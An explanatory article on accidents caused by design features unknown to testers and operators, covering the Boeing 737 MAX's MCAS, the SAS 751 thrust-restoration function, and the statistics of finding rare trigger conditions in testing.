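# Accidents caused by design features that testers and operators did not know existed

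## What it means for a design feature to be unknown, and why tests miss it

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a false sensor reading caused MCAS, a flight control function that the pilots' manual did not describe, to push the nose down more than 20 times.

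A hidden feature is a behaviour built into a system that at least one group responsible for testing, approving or operating the system does not know about. MCAS is an example. Such a feature can lie dormant for years because it acts only under its trigger condition, a particular combination of inputs, timing and internal state. It can be hidden from the pilot who flies with it but familiar to the engineer who wrote it. The term does not imply concealment, since it covers behaviour that nobody had noticed as well as behaviour that someone decided to leave out of a manual.

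### Why a hidden feature is not a broken part

Engineers use the word "failure" narrowly. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines it as a component's inability to perform its intended function, which is set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even if its behavior destroyed the vehicle. Leveson's example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for the legs. The onboard software treated these signals as proof of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The probe crashed, although neither the legs nor the software had failed. Leveson distinguishes such component interaction accidents from component failure accidents, in which something breaks.

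Accidents often combine an ordinary fault with an unknown design feature. On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor was faulty and read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The fault triggered MCAS, which then responded to the high reading as designed. A new sensor would have corrected the fault on that aircraft but left the design feature in place across the fleet.

Engineers usually protect against a part breaking by adding a second part of the same kind. This does little against a hidden feature in software, because two computers running the same program will do the same thing when they encounter the same trigger condition. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out. Its faults are present for as long as it is in use, and chance affects only which inputs it receives.

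After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and in unplanned ways. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of his analysis but reject his conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. They write that Perrow concentrated on parts that fail, whereas working parts can also combine unsafely. Engineers can also guard against an outcome without knowing everything that could cause it, just as a ship carries lifeboats whatever might sink it. This seems right, but somebody must first think of the outcome, and the protection can create new hazards. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted as an extra safety feature,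 broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Who knows, and how the knowledge should travel

Designers write a feature, or assemble the parts that together produce it. Testers check the system before it enters service, and may work inside or outside the company that made it. Certifiers approve it for use, either as a public authority or on an authority's behalf. Operators are the pilots, reactor crews and radiotherapy technicians who run the system, and the organisations that employ them. These four groups can overlap. For example, a manufacturer's own engineers may sign approvals for the regulator. The members of a group also rarely all know the same things, so one engineer may know of a feature while a colleague does not.

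Most of the knowledge about a system starts with its designers and has to reach everyone else through documents. Testers work from the specification, which sets out what the system should do. Certifiers rely heavily on the safety assessment, the maker's formal analysis of what can fail, how likely each failure is and how bad the result would be. In US airliner certification, the maker classes each hazard from minor to catastrophic, and the NTSB explains that the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on that class. An omission at this stage, or too mild a class, can therefore affect every later step. Operators learn about the system from the manual and from training. Only incident reports carry information from operators back to the maker and the certifier, and by then the feature has already acted at least once.

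A fact can also be written down in the design record (the specifications, code, analyses, manuals and memos about a design) and still reach hardly anyone. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found MCAS described in fragments across several certification documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous model. Some FAA staff may also have had a briefing. But the FAA probably did not know about MCAS in the sense that matters for safety, because no reader could easily have put together from those documents what the function did and which signals it depended on.

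### How testers choose their tests

*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, notes that modern aircraft software cannot be tested exhaustively. A single logical decision with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testers therefore have to choose which cases to run, and they base those choices on the requirements, failures that somebody has imagined, and past accidents.

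The most systematic tests are based on requirements. For each thing the system should do, a tester writes cases that check whether it does it. Such tests miss behaviour that no requirement mentions, and aviation has a technique for addressing this gap. Under DO-178B, the older standard for aircraft software that Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe, developers of the most critical programs must measure how thoroughly their requirement-based tests exercise the code. Besides running every line, they must show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome by itself. For 20 conditions joined by "and", this takes 21 tests, while testing every combination would take about a million. The measurement also reveals code that the tests never reach, which means that either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. In a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, the extra tests found important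 errors.

This catches functions that nobody asked for. It is much less effective when somebody asked for a function but nobody thought through its consequences, because the tests for that function run the code and pass.

Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* sets out a more general scheme, with three properties on which an authority could base its approval. The written description of intended behaviour must correctly and completely capture what the stakeholders want. The system must do what the description requires. Any part of the system that the description does not require must have no unacceptable impact, which the paper calls "innocuity". NASA's *Software Assurance Objectives Hierarchy* has a similar top-level aim, that software performs "only what is intended". Daw and Holloway's scheme assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and applicants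 must state this assumption but need not justify it. A hidden feature is often a sign that one of the stakeholders lacked that knowledge.

Safety assessments lead to further tests, in which test pilots face an imagined failure in a simulator. Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. According to the NTSB, Boeing tested this by moving the simulated stabilizer (the horizontal tail surface that MCAS controls) at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it, and assessing how pilots responded. Boeing did not feed MCAS a false sensor value, so the test lacked the other cockpit warnings that such a value sets off. The pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the crew of Lion Air 610 did.

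The remaining tests come from past accidents. Engineers call this approach fly-fix-fly. It works well when designs change slowly, because new aircraft then tend to go wrong in familiar ways. It cannot prevent the first accident of a new kind, so *Engineering a Safer World* calls for more effort to prevent that first one.

If a feature does not appear in the requirements, the failures testers have imagined, or the records of past accidents, no one writes a test for it. Testers can run into it only by luck, while checking something else.

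### The arithmetic of a rare trigger condition

Suppose that the trigger condition arises in one random test in a million, so that p = 0.000001. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is also the formula that Butler and Finelli use for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. With 10,000 tests it comes to 0.00995, or about 1%. A million tests give 63%, which may surprise anyone who expected certainty at that point. For a 95% chance the tester needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about three million tests.

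Passing 10,000 tests is almost no evidence that a one-in-a-million trigger doesn't exist, and ordinary use soon adds up to far more than 10,000 trials. A fleet that meets ten million comparable situations in a year would hit the trigger about ten times on average. Language models also get far more use than testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day.

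Random testing cannot establish the reliability required of the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets rarely allow more than ten. Approval therefore has to rely on analysis, which depends on what the analysts know about the design.

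A tester who knows that the feature exists and what triggers it can set up that condition and needs only one test instead of three million. The tester needs to know both things. The people who ran Boeing's simulator tests knew about MCAS but did not reproduce the false reading that later triggered it.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the situations the system will meet in service, each with the same chance, p, of containing the trigger. Real test programmes break this assumption in ways that can make the trigger easier or harder to find. Testers deliberately push inputs to extremes, so they will find a trigger near an extreme far sooner than the formula predicts. But 10,000 variations on the same few flights are worth much less than 10,000 independent tests. And if the trigger needs a machine that has been running for days, but the testers restart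 the machine before every run, p is zero in the laboratory and no number of tests will reveal the trigger.

Statistical methods can fix part of this problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often each class should occur in practice, when the mix of test cases differs from the mix in real use. This helps when testers sampled a class too thinly, but not when they never thought of it, because there are no results to re-weight. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by seeking to control the probability of meeting a kind of failure not yet seen, without requiring the developer to list every kind in advance. The method still needs independent inputs, a fixed pattern of use and a way to decide whether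 an output is a failure. Without a way to recognise failures, a tester could trigger an unknown feature, see it act and mistake the result for normal behaviour.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a video and audio library inside most browsers and phones, shows that a high test count can mislead. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site citing a statement by the AI company Anthropic. The flaw was 16 years old when one of Anthropic's models found it. If each run had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw, five million runs would have triggered it with a probability above 99%. Evidently the runs did not have that chance, because a test can execute a line without creating the condition in which it misbehaves. Anthropic says that many of the flaws its model found in widely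 used software were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was 27.

### Flight terms and the order of the cases

Several of the cases involve aircraft or a rocket, so a few terms need defining. The faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. An inertial reference unit uses its own gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a vehicle's motion and attitude (which way it is pointing).

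The cases are in order of who knew about the feature, because the remedy depends on it. They start with features that the maker knew about and the operators did not, and move towards a flaw in an airliner that nobody had found. Circuits and language models whose features no person wrote come after these. If the maker knew, a page in a manual or an hour of training might have prevented the accident. But nobody can disclose a feature that nobody has found, so people must either look for it or limit the damage it can do.

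## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight control function left out of the pilots' manual

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. Because the old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

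During certification, pilots fly a fast, tightening spiral called a wind-up turn. When they did this in the 737 MAX, the nose tended to pitch up further and they felt the control column's resistance slacken. US rules require the column to resist the pilot's pull smoothly as the angle of attack rises. Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem. They then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose automatically. Boeing later said it left MCAS out of the manual because airline pilots do not fly wind-up turns with passengers on board.

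### How MCAS worked

Pilots can also trim the stabilizer that MCAS moved (adjust its angle) with a switch on the control column or a wheel beside their seats. The column moves the elevator, a smaller hinged surface on the stabilizer's rear edge. If the stabilizer is trimmed far enough nose-down, it can overpower the elevator, so that a pilot cannot raise the nose even by pulling the column all the way back.

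On the delivered aircraft, MCAS used the angle of attack from only one of the two sensors at a time. It could act when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the reading passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switch, but this also reset MCAS, which would act again five seconds after they released the switch if the reading was still high.

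With a working sensor, this process ended by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. But if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose did not change the reading, and MCAS kept activating. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total, so a pilot who undid only 2 degrees each time would be half a degree further nose-down after every cycle. Pulling back hard on the column cut off automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had disabled that protection for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling hard in a turn.

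### How the function grew, and who heard about it

The first version of MCAS was much weaker. It could move the stabilizer only about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the g-forces and the angle of attack were high. According to the statement of facts that Boeing accepts as true in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), this version could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound (Mach 0.6 to 0.8).

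Boeing then extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which covers take-off and landing. The tail produces less force at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move further (2.5 degrees) to have the same effect. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, since an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without high g-forces. A single false sensor reading could now trigger a large movement close to the ground. Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

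Two separate groups at the FAA needed to know that the function's speed range had grown. Boeing told staff in the group that decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards. The Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots would need to move from the previous 737 to the MAX. Boeing had briefed it on the original version in 2015 but did not tell it about the expansion.

Boeing had a strong commercial interest in the second group's decision. It wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a computer or tablet in a few hours. A higher level could have meant sessions in a full-flight simulator. Courthouse News reports that under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the price of each aircraft would fall by $1 million if pilots needed additional training.

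Senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the Aircraft Evaluation Group asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The chief technical pilot may not have known about it either. In November, while flying a MAX simulator, he found MCAS operating at low speed and told a colleague in an internal chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them.

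So the people responsible for informing the training officials learned of the change from a simulator session, more than seven months after the approval. The statement of facts describes what followed as the crime. According to it, the two men knew from then on that the FAA had based its provisional training decision on outdated information, and they did not correct it. Instead, the chief technical pilot twice asked for MCAS to be deleted from the FAA's training report, on the ground that it operated outside normal flight. The FAA published that report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. Boeing admitted all this, but a Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

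In 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name internally and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that routinely adjusts the stabilizer as the aircraft's speed changes. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

Boeing disputes the conclusion that it hid anything. In a 2020 letter to Congress, it wrote that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. The House committee concedes that regulators received such information, that the Speed Trim label was technically accurate, and that deliberate deception is hard to tell from poor judgement in this case. But the information reached the FAA in scattered pieces, and the JATR panel believed that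 fully informed staff would probably have demanded a special review, which would likely have identified the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevator.

### What Boeing's own people had found

In late 2012 Boeing's test pilots tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One of them took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. According to Aviation Week, a failure that takes 10 seconds or more to counter can count as catastrophic, which would have required specific design safeguards. Boeing decided, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped place the failure in the less severe "major" class.

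This was a single reaction by one pilot, and other pilots in the tests responded faster. The session also took place before Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed, so it did not directly test the version on the planes that crashed. But the test pilots had more reason to expect trouble than an airline crew just after take-off. Boeing recorded the result in an internal requirements document in 2015, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and repeated it in later revisions through 2018. The company never shared the result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to.

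In December 2015 another Boeing employee, who was authorised to represent the FAA, asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS or whether the software made some check. In 2016 staff raised concerns about false readings and about whether a pilot could counter repeated MCAS activations. These two weaknesses later combined in both crashes. The House investigators found that Boeing colleagues did not investigate the concerns thoroughly and dismissed some of them, and that the FAA did not hear of them.

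The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee in 2020 that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Others at Boeing knew this, but the information had not reached the person with the authority to act on it. This weakens the simple account that Boeing understood the hazard and kept quiet. His approval therefore provided less protection than it appeared to.

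A 2012 design memo included a cockpit warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing dropped it, later explaining that the existing Speed Trim warning light covered the function. Pilots would have learned from the dropped light that MCAS existed, though it would not have warned them of an unwanted activation.

The other indication was an "AOA DISAGREE" message, meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. The FAA had certified it as standard equipment, but it did not work on most of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional angle-of-attack display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing found the mistake in 2017 and went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots. A working message would not have mentioned MCAS, but it would have pointed crews and mechanics towards the faulty part.

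### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor was miscalibrated, and on the evening flight to Jakarta it triggered MCAS. The two pilots struggled against nose-down movements they could not explain. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised that the stabilizer was moving when it should not and told them to use two cutout switches that disconnect its electric motor. This stopped MCAS. The crew trimmed by hand for most of the flight and landed safely.

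The captain wrote up the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabilizer movements, the use of the cutout switches, and the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The sensor stayed on the aircraft.

Flight 610 took off with a new crew at about 06:20 the next morning. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it stopped when they extended the flaps again. The crew had no way to know this, and when they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS started pushing the nose down again.

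For several minutes the captain kept the aircraft flying by using the trim switch to counter each MCAS movement of the stabilizer. Meanwhile the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which covered the symptoms on their instruments but not the stabilizer. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control. The first officer reversed only part of MCAS's stabilizer movements, so the nose-down angle built up and the aircraft dived into the sea, at 06:31 according to Code7700, a website for professional pilots.

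The previous flight showed that the runaway-stabilizer procedure could work even for people who had never heard of MCAS, but its third pilot was free to watch the trim wheel because he wasn't flying the aircraft. An accurate log entry might have alerted the mechanics and the next crew, and a description of MCAS in the manual might have helped the earlier captain recognize which of the many symptoms mattered.

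### What pilots learned between the crashes

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer move nose-down repeatedly. Boeing told crews to follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure, and the FAA made that instruction mandatory the next day. Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's order mentioned MCAS. Boeing did not send operators a message naming and explaining it until 10 November, after airlines had asked for more information.

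By then Boeing and the FAA had also concluded that the software needed changing, but they judged the interim risk acceptable because they assumed that crews who had read the bulletin would respond correctly. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

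### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa at about 08:38 on 10 March 2019, in clear weather and with no known technical problem. Within a minute of take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 75 degrees and the right one about 15. The stick shaker started, as it had on the Lion Air flight.

At about 08:40, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed it part of the way back. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move because the crew had disconnected the motor.

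The pilots had identified the right procedure and carried out its main step, cutting power to the stabilizer's trim motor, but the stabilizer was still well nose-down when they did. The engines were near take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating and the airflow pressed harder on the stabilizer. The crew tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and found it too stiff. They held the nose up with the column for about two and a half minutes.

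Shortly after 08:43 the pilots restored electric power, evidently to raise the nose with the trim switch, and pressed the switch briefly twice. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time. The aircraft dived into a field before 08:44, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

The November bulletin said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches, but it did not make clear that at high speed their ability to recover might depend on this step. The crew had to work this out in less than a minute with the stick shaker rattling. Telling operators what a feature does is therefore not always enough to make it safe. An ordinary crew under stress must also be able to carry out the recovery, and nobody had shown that they could.

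### Boeing's reasoning, and the other causes

Boeing had expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabilizer, whatever had caused it. Pilots of earlier 737s already learned a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which was to control the aircraft with the column and trim switch and then use the cutout switches. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, told Congress that the company wanted manuals to contain only what pilots needed to fly the aircraft. This argument has some merit, since important functions would be hard to find in a manual that described every software function. The procedure had also saved the Lion Air aircraft on the night before the crash.

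The assumption that pilots would recognise the fault quickly was the weak point. In a typical runaway, the stabilizer moves continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch and started again after a pause, so each press seemed to solve the problem. Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for the routine ones of Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. The sensor also set off other alarms, each with its own checklist.

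Indonesian investigators faulted Lion Air as well as Boeing for the crash of flight 610. Their final report lists nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The investigators called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate", The Phnom Penh Post reports, but they also found that Lion Air's maintenance crews had failed to catch the miscalibrated sensor. The mechanic produced photographs as proof that he had tested it, but investigators determined that they showed a different aircraft. Investigators also criticised how the flight crew shared tasks and communicated, although each pilot had more than 4,000 hours on the 737.

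Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, traced the false reading to electrical faults present since the aircraft was built. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but thought something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. It also objected that the Ethiopian investigators had given too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust and their limited use of electric trim. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, pointed to poor coordination between the pilots, which it said began before MCAS first activated.

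These criticisms are relevant to how airlines train pilots, and slower flight would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. But they do less to excuse the design, because birds sometimes strike sensors and mechanics sometimes install faulty parts, and a certified airliner should not need an exceptional crew to survive either. If the NTSB is right that a bird hit the sensor, the second crash is the clearer example of a hidden feature, because an ordinary mishap was enough to trigger it.

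### The prosecution of Boeing

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA's training officials, not whether the aircraft was safe. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, equal to what the company had saved by avoiding simulator training.

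Prosecutors said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud, according to the chronology in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December.

In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed to drop the charge. In return Boeing accepted a further penalty of $243.6 million, paid another $444.5 million into a fund for the families, and promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. It again admitted that its conduct had been a crime. Fortune (2025) noted that the agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary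 accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether dropping the case served the public interest. The court declined to rehear the appeals in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing has therefore not been tried on the charge.

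The same ruling attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This explanation fits Lion Air 610 much better than Ethiopian 302, which took off four months after Boeing explained MCAS to airlines.

Civil claims have continued. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born United Nations employee who died on the Ethiopian flight (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose name is on the Fifth Circuit case, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the crash (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

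### The repaired aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada did, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. Boeing also limited MCAS to a single activation in response to a false reading, and capped its force so that pilots can always override it with the control column. The message that warns pilots when the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft, the manuals describe MCAS, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. A US law passed in 2022 requires further changes across the fleet, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence a false stall warning.

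The software changes matter more than the new pages in the manual, because they protect even a crew that has forgotten or never read those pages. But they address only MCAS. The aircraft's LEAP-1B engines contained another function that many pilots had not heard of, and it became widely known only after bird strikes in 2023.

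## Safety functions that pilots had not heard of: SAS 751 and the LEAP-1B engine

Pilots encountered an automatic function they knew nothing about long before the LEAP-1B existed. On 27 December 1991, Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751 lost both engines just over a minute after taking off from Stockholm's Arlanda airport for Copenhagen. The captain glided the McDonnell Douglas MD-81 out of low cloud and into a field, where the fuselage broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived, though one passenger suffered a disabling back injury.

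According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the previous evening's flight from Zurich had left very cold fuel in the MD-81's wing tanks, and a transparent layer called clear ice formed on top of the wings overnight. The MD-81's engines sit behind the wings, on either side of the rear fuselage. When the wings flexed at take-off, the ice broke off, flew into both engines and bent the fan blades at the front.

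### Why more thrust harms a surging engine

A jet engine's compressor pushes air into a combustion section where the pressure is already high. If damage disturbs the airflow, the compressor may no longer manage this, and the air shoots violently back the way it came. This is called a surge, and the people on board hear a bang and feel a jolt like heavy braking. An engine often recovers by itself, but if the disturbance persists, it surges again, and each surge strains the parts inside. Increasing power makes the surges stronger, but pilots can normally stop them by reducing power enough, because this lowers the pressure that the compressor must overcome.

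On flight 751, a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) added power. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81 Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 751, OY-KHO* explains that many airlines cut thrust sharply soon after take-off to reduce noise. If an engine failed at that low setting, the aircraft could start to descend, so ATR automatically restored thrust. After ATR was certified in 1983, McDonnell Douglas made it standard equipment, even for airlines such as SAS that did not use the noise procedure.

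ATR armed itself once the aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground. It detected a failed engine by comparing the two engines, and activated if their pressure ratios differed by at least 0.25 and their fan speeds by at least 7 percentage points. The pressure ratio is an engine's outlet pressure divided by its inlet pressure, and indicates thrust. When the right engine first surged, the ratios were 1.943 and 1.657, a difference of 0.286, and the fan speeds were 19.4 points apart, so the surge met the test for an engine failure.

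The autothrottle could only move both throttle levers together, so ATR also increased power on the engine that had triggered it. The designers had accepted this because they assumed that opening the throttle of a failed engine would do no harm. They were wrong about an engine that was surging but still running. The Swedish board found that the FAA had not foreseen this possibility when it approved ATR, and that the accident first revealed the risk.

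### The flight

The board reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders. The times below run from the moment the captain raised the nose for take-off.

| Time (min:s) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | The captain raises the nose. Ice breaks off the wings and enters the engines. |
| 0:25 | The right engine surges for the first time, at 1,124 feet. About a second later, ATR switches the autothrottle to a higher thrust setting. |
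| 0:35 | The throttle levers start to move forward. |
| 0:43 | The captain has pulled the right lever back slightly, but the surging continues. |
| 1:04 | The left engine starts to surge. The pilots do not notice. |
| 1:16 | The right engine fails. |
| 1:18 | The left engine fails, at 3,206 feet. |
| 4:07 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

The captain responded correctly by pulling back the right lever, but ATR cancelled most of the reduction. ATR had already moved the lever forward by about 7% of its range, so when he pulled it back by about 10%, it ended up only 3% below its original position. It started forward again as soon as he let go. The board could not establish whether the full 10% reduction would have stopped the surging.

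ATR was meant to protect the aircraft after the loss of one engine, but it probably destroyed the left engine. It probably did less harm to the right engine, where the ice had damaged more critical parts of the fan blades. The throttles were at about 70% of their range when the right engine first surged, and the left throttle had reached 89% by the time the left engine began to surge. The board concluded that the left engine would probably not have surged at its original thrust.

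The pilots could have noticed ATR operating only from small changes in the cockpit. The throttle levers moved, a few letters changed on a display, and one button went dark as another lit up. ATR had no warning light, although the aircraft did have one for a separate function that added fuel after an engine failure. The vibration also made the instruments hard to read. A pilot who understood what was happening could have disconnected the autothrottle at once with a switch on either throttle lever.

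### What SAS knew, and what its manuals contained

The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation found that nobody within SAS knew about ATR, although the airline had two manuals that described it. The flight manual covered it under a heading about cutting thrust for noise abatement, so an airline that did not use that procedure had little reason to read the section. The manufacturer's crew operating manual mentioned it under a heading about selecting the autopilot's take-off mode. Neither manual used the name Automatic Thrust Restoration, which entered the manuals only in 1992. McDonnell Douglas had also left the function out of its procedures for test-flying new aircraft before delivery.

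The board wrote that every operator has a duty to know these manuals and that a careful enough reading should have led SAS to notice the function and train its pilots.

Thomas Haueter of the American NTSB, which assisted the Swedish investigators, wrote in a letter on the draft report that SAS should have known about ATR because the documents supplied with the aircraft described it. He saw no support for the finding that the airline did not know. He also doubted that SAS had failed to train its pilots to recognise surges. The first officer had suggested a compressor stall about ten seconds after the first surge, and two SAS pilots travelling as passengers had also recognised the problem. Haueter wanted the report to list the crew's actions as a contributing cause, because the pilots had not reduced power enough and had not used the emergency checklist.

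He had a point about recognition, at least for the right engine. His criticism of the checklist is weaker, because in a simulator trial, reaching the first action on the list took about as long as the engines took to break up. His argument about ATR shows that SAS had the information, but not that anyone there had absorbed it, so the airline could have been unaware of ATR even if it was at fault for not knowing.

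Pilots may not know a fact even when it is documented where their airline could find it. It has to reach them, and they have to recall it when they need it. That usually requires someone at the airline to realise that the passage matters to its own flights, and nobody at SAS had. Even a diligent reader would have learned only that the aircraft could add thrust after an engine failure. Nobody had yet written that a surge could set the function off, so the reader would have had to work that out alone to see the danger.

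### How much the ice mattered

The board named SAS's inadequate routines for removing clear ice as the cause of the accident. It listed ATR only as a contributing cause, along with the pilots' lack of training in dealing with surges. This ordering seems right, because ATR would probably not have activated on that flight without the ice.

SAS had also received warnings about ice for years. Clear ice had seriously damaged an engine on a related aircraft in 1985, and the manufacturer had repeatedly written to airlines about the danger. On the night before the accident, a technician saw ice on the wings at about 2 a.m., but no instruction required him to tell the mechanic who would check the aircraft in the morning. That mechanic climbed a ladder, put one knee on the left wing and felt the front of it by hand. The ice was further back, out of his reach. He did not check again after the de-icing.

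The same team, under a different mechanic, also left clear ice on another SAS MD-81, which took off from Arlanda 18 minutes later. When it landed in Oslo, ice still covered about 20% of one wing and 30% of the other, and SAS later had to replace five damaged fan blades.

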